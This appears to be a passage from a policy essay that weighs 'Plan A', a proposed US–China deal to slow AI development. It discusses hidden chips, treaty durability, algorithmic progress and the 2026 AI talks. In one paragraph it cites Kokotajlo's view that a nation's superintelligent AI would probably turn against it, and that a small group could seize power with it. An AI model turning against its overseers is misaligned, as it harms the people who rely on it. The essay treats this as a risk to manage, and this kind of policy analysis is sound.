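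Cotra's simple model, in which labor and compute matter equally, gives a rough estimate of how much that gap would slow the secret project. If the project had less compute but just as much labor, its speed would fall by the square root of the gap, to about an eighth or a ninth of the leading company's. Plan D's one-year takeoff would then take eight or nine years. But AIs do most of the labor during takeoff, and they also need chips. If labor fell by the same factor as compute, takeoff would take 60 to 80 years.

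The result is less comfortable if more chips are missing. Alexander writes that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 3 million of the 200 million unaccounted for. (The scenario itself puts the hidden share at no more than about 1 percent.)

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Leading company's advantage | Takeoff if only compute is short | Takeoff if AI labor is short too |
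|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 60–80 times | 8–9 years | 60–80 years |
| 3 million | 10–13 times | 3–4 years | 10–13 years |

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade, close to the bottom-right figure. That would be long enough for Plan A, but three or four years would not. The argument therefore depends on AIs doing most of the research, which seems likely late in a takeoff but less certain at the start.

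Past smuggling suggests that 500,000 is not a worst case. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces nearly 300,000 of them through indictments and investigative reporting. Many of those chips will be old or broken by 2029, and companies use many of them for ordinary business, but China still acquired that many despite American efforts to stop it.

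A secret project would also benefit from Plan A's openness, because it could read everything the legal projects publish. The agreement therefore steers companies toward larger training runs and away from better algorithms, since a secret project could copy a published algorithm but not a data center. By 2034 the legal projects would together have 120,000 times as much compute as a secret project that still had 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even if that project made a breakthrough, it would face a far larger number of AIs at the level of top experts.

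### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Even if governments can count chips, they still have to decide which AI to forbid. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks who would set the capability thresholds and who would inspect facilities linked to the military. He argues that a shared fear of uncontrolled AI doesn't settle disputes over relative power.

Plan A requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to build or use. Because the research is public, rival companies and outside auditors can check each argument and report problems. This should make dangers easier to spot, but it doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements. An American inspector could sincerely consider a Chinese model dangerous, while Beijing could suspect that Washington only wanted to hold back a competitor.

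Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests choosing warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a pandemic worse than any so far. People who now oppose a slowdown would agree to consider one if enough of these signs appeared within a set time. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and likes it in theory, but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it. People have already ignored many events that they once called red lines.

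Warning signs would work better in a treaty than in a public debate. If both countries had already installed the monitoring equipment, they would only have to argue about whether the agreed events had happened. That would still leave room for bad faith, but much less than negotiating the whole response during a crisis would.

### Terms that both governments could accept

Friedman's main objection is that the deal would attract China for the same reasons Washington would reject it. China would get access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

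A critic whom Mowshowitz quotes reaches a similar conclusion about China, arguing that Beijing might accept equality in AI but would never accept a deal that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that, if so, there may be no terms both countries would accept. But he points out that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them, and that both countries would gain a great deal from this one.

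The 35–20 split would be hard for both countries to accept. The United States now has about seven times as much compute as China, and under Plan A it would have 1.75 times as much. American politicians could describe this as giving away most of their lead, and Chinese politicians could describe it as agreeing to second place.

Kokotajlo answers that the United States needs the deal for its own safety. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn against it, but he thinks its superintelligent AI probably would under current conditions. A small group that controlled such an AI could also take over the country from within. If a president believes this, giving up part of the lead is reasonable, but otherwise Friedman's objection is close to decisive.

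One reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues doubted that a government with such beliefs would stop at regulation. It would have strong political reasons to take over the AI companies, and the Defense Production Act might allow it to. Nationalization could simplify a deal, because the two governments would directly control everything they were negotiating about. But it would concentrate the power that Plan A tries to spread among dozens of companies.

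### Better algorithms

Limits on chips become weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes a million H100-equivalents in 2030, and better algorithms reduce this 1.8-fold every year. By 2040 it would take about 2,800, the amount a company can own unnoticed in the first year of Plan A. If the reduction were threefold a year, 17 would be enough.

Alexander accepts that such a deal stops working once anyone can train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. Governments can easily slow algorithmic progress, but stopping it might require measures that look authoritarian. The goal of Plan A is therefore to solve alignment before algorithms get that good. Its transparency rules make this harder because they spread every efficient method that companies discover.

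The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, but the treaty would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. People would keep access to today's safe applications. The proposal is much closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

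On paper, the treaty deals with better algorithms more directly, but enforcing the ban would mean watching scientists as well as data centers, because a few people with modest computers can do research that satellites can't detect. The technology writer Ramez Naam already thinks that Plan A violates the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and privacy. Mowshowitz considers the comparison with authoritarian governments exaggerated, since limits on compute affect few people directly. A ban on publishing or pursuing certain ideas would be harder to defend.

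Nate Soares, who also works at the institute, doubts that Plan A would succeed as written but doesn't oppose trying it. He thinks it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

### Would the deal outlast its signers?

Plan A has to last eleven years. Alexander considers its collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and uses nuclear arms control as a guide. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

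The Iran deal is the more worrying precedent because it failed when the US changed presidents. Barack Obama agreed to it in 2015, and Donald Trump withdrew in 2018. In Plan A, the winner of the 2028 election makes the US–China deal, and the winners of the 2032 and 2036 elections have to keep it. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to leave, but ratification takes a two-thirds majority.

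China has no comparable timetable. Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and has no designated successor. He will turn 76 in 2029 and 87 in 2040, so a new leader will probably take over while the deal is in force. The Communist Party usually changes leaders at its congresses, which are due in 2027, 2032 and 2037, but illness or death could force a change at any time. A new leader still building support might find it hard to defend foreign inspections.

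If each of the two American elections and one Chinese succession has a 20 percent chance of ending the deal, the deal has a 51 percent chance (0.8^3) of lasting until 2040. If the risk is 10 percent each time, the chance is 73 percent. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has no planned end date and lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Three more changes of leader at 20 percent each would reduce its chance of survival to 26 percent.

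The current calm between the two countries also depends on their leaders. Brookings expects it to continue because it serves the larger goals of both Trump and Xi, which suggests that it could end when either leaves office. Unofficial contacts can last longer. Brookings notes that an earlier joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons grew out of a dialogue that people outside government kept going under different American administrations when official talks had stopped.

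Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to limit the damage if the deal collapses. Tom Davidson, who has modeled AI takeoff, worries that chips would pile up during a long pause. In Plan A, the world would have 300 times as much compute in 2034 as in 2029, so a new race would be far faster than the one the deal prevented. Destroying the data centers built since 2029 would leave both countries with roughly the compute they had then.

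By 2035, however, AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in the scenario, so destroying the compute would wreck both economies. This gives leaders a strong reason to keep the deal, but it also makes the threat hard to believe, and a mistaken order could be disastrous. The data centers also need a willing host, and one skeptic in Mowshowitz's collection can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers when Canada was chosen because it is an easy target.

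### US–China talks in late 2026

Actual diplomacy is still at a very early stage. On September 21, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the two governments were seeking a dialogue. Three days later, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held the first round during trade talks in the United States. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel.

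Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to have a channel for promptly warning each other about serious incidents involving their AI models. As of November 17, the next round of talks was still due, and public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, at their Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to the headline of BigGo Finance's report.

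A warning channel would be useful, particularly if one country mistook the other's accident for an attack, but it is a much smaller step than inspections or limits on training. Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks lets negotiators exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or minerals, but a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI dialogue too.

Optimists think Trump's taste for bilateral deals could lead the two countries to cooperate on shared risks even while they compete, as AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues. Unofficial discussion also continues, including an October event at Brookings about what the official talks could do, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

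Timing is a serious problem for Plan A. Its deal comes in 2029, "only in the nick of time", because AI would otherwise automate its own research in 2030. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that there was about a 50 percent chance of AI doing so by the end of 2028. In its November update, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project said a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. If either date is right, the president elected in 2028 will take office too late to make the deal, and Trump and Xi will have two years at most to turn a proposed warning channel into a verified slowdown.

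The project no longer insists on starting with China, partly because time may be short. In August it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement later. Hamamoto lists its tentative options, including a temporary pause and a rule that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers. Slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have fewer advanced models to imitate and fewer algorithms to steal. That effect would shrink if Chinese companies caught up and made more of the discoveries themselves.

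### Would a naturally later AGI make a deal easier?

If AGI is still some years away in the mid-2030s for technical reasons, the two governments will negotiate under different conditions. Most helpfully, they may be closer to parity. When neither country expects to win, each gives up little by accepting an equal split, and Friedman's objection is much weaker. But this period might be short. If China expected to pull ahead after 2040, it would have the same reason to refuse a deal that the United States has now. Beijing would find the 35–20 split that might tempt it in 2029 insulting ten years later.

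Verification should also improve. Alexander estimates that the monitoring devices for Plan A need one or two years of development. With ten years, engineers could test them in ordinary data centers, let both countries try to cheat, and then fix the flaws. Each government would also have learned whether the other sends honest warnings after an accident.

Public pressure for an agreement could grow or fade. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Another decade of job losses and accidents could bring many more people to their side. If superintelligence kept failing to arrive, though, most voters would probably stop worrying about it. Buterin says he would side with Plan A's critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology. Mowshowitz,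 who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

Each election would bring another chance to reach a deal. If the presidents elected in 2028, 2032 and 2036 each had an independent 10 percent chance of reaching one, the chance of at least one deal would be 27 percent. A deal that started later would also have to survive fewer changes of leader before AGI arrived.

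Waiting could make a deal harder, mainly because of the chip supply. Today a few companies design nearly all AI chips and a few factories make them, mostly outside China, so their records show where the chips went. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's suggests that Chinese factories make roughly 4 percent of the world's AI compute. If they could hide a tenth of their output, that would be 0.4 percent of the world total. If they made half of the world's AI compute, they could hide 5 percent, more than three times the share that Alexander's estimate of a decade assumes. Better algorithms would also make each hidden chip more useful.

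A later deal would therefore probably be fairer but harder to verify. The two governments could make verification easier by agreeing in the early 2030s to inspections of chip factories, before they agree on any limits on AI. China's factories would still be making a small share of the world's AI compute, so Beijing would have less to hide and less to lose than in 2040. In return, the United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors at its own factories, probably while it was still well ahead.
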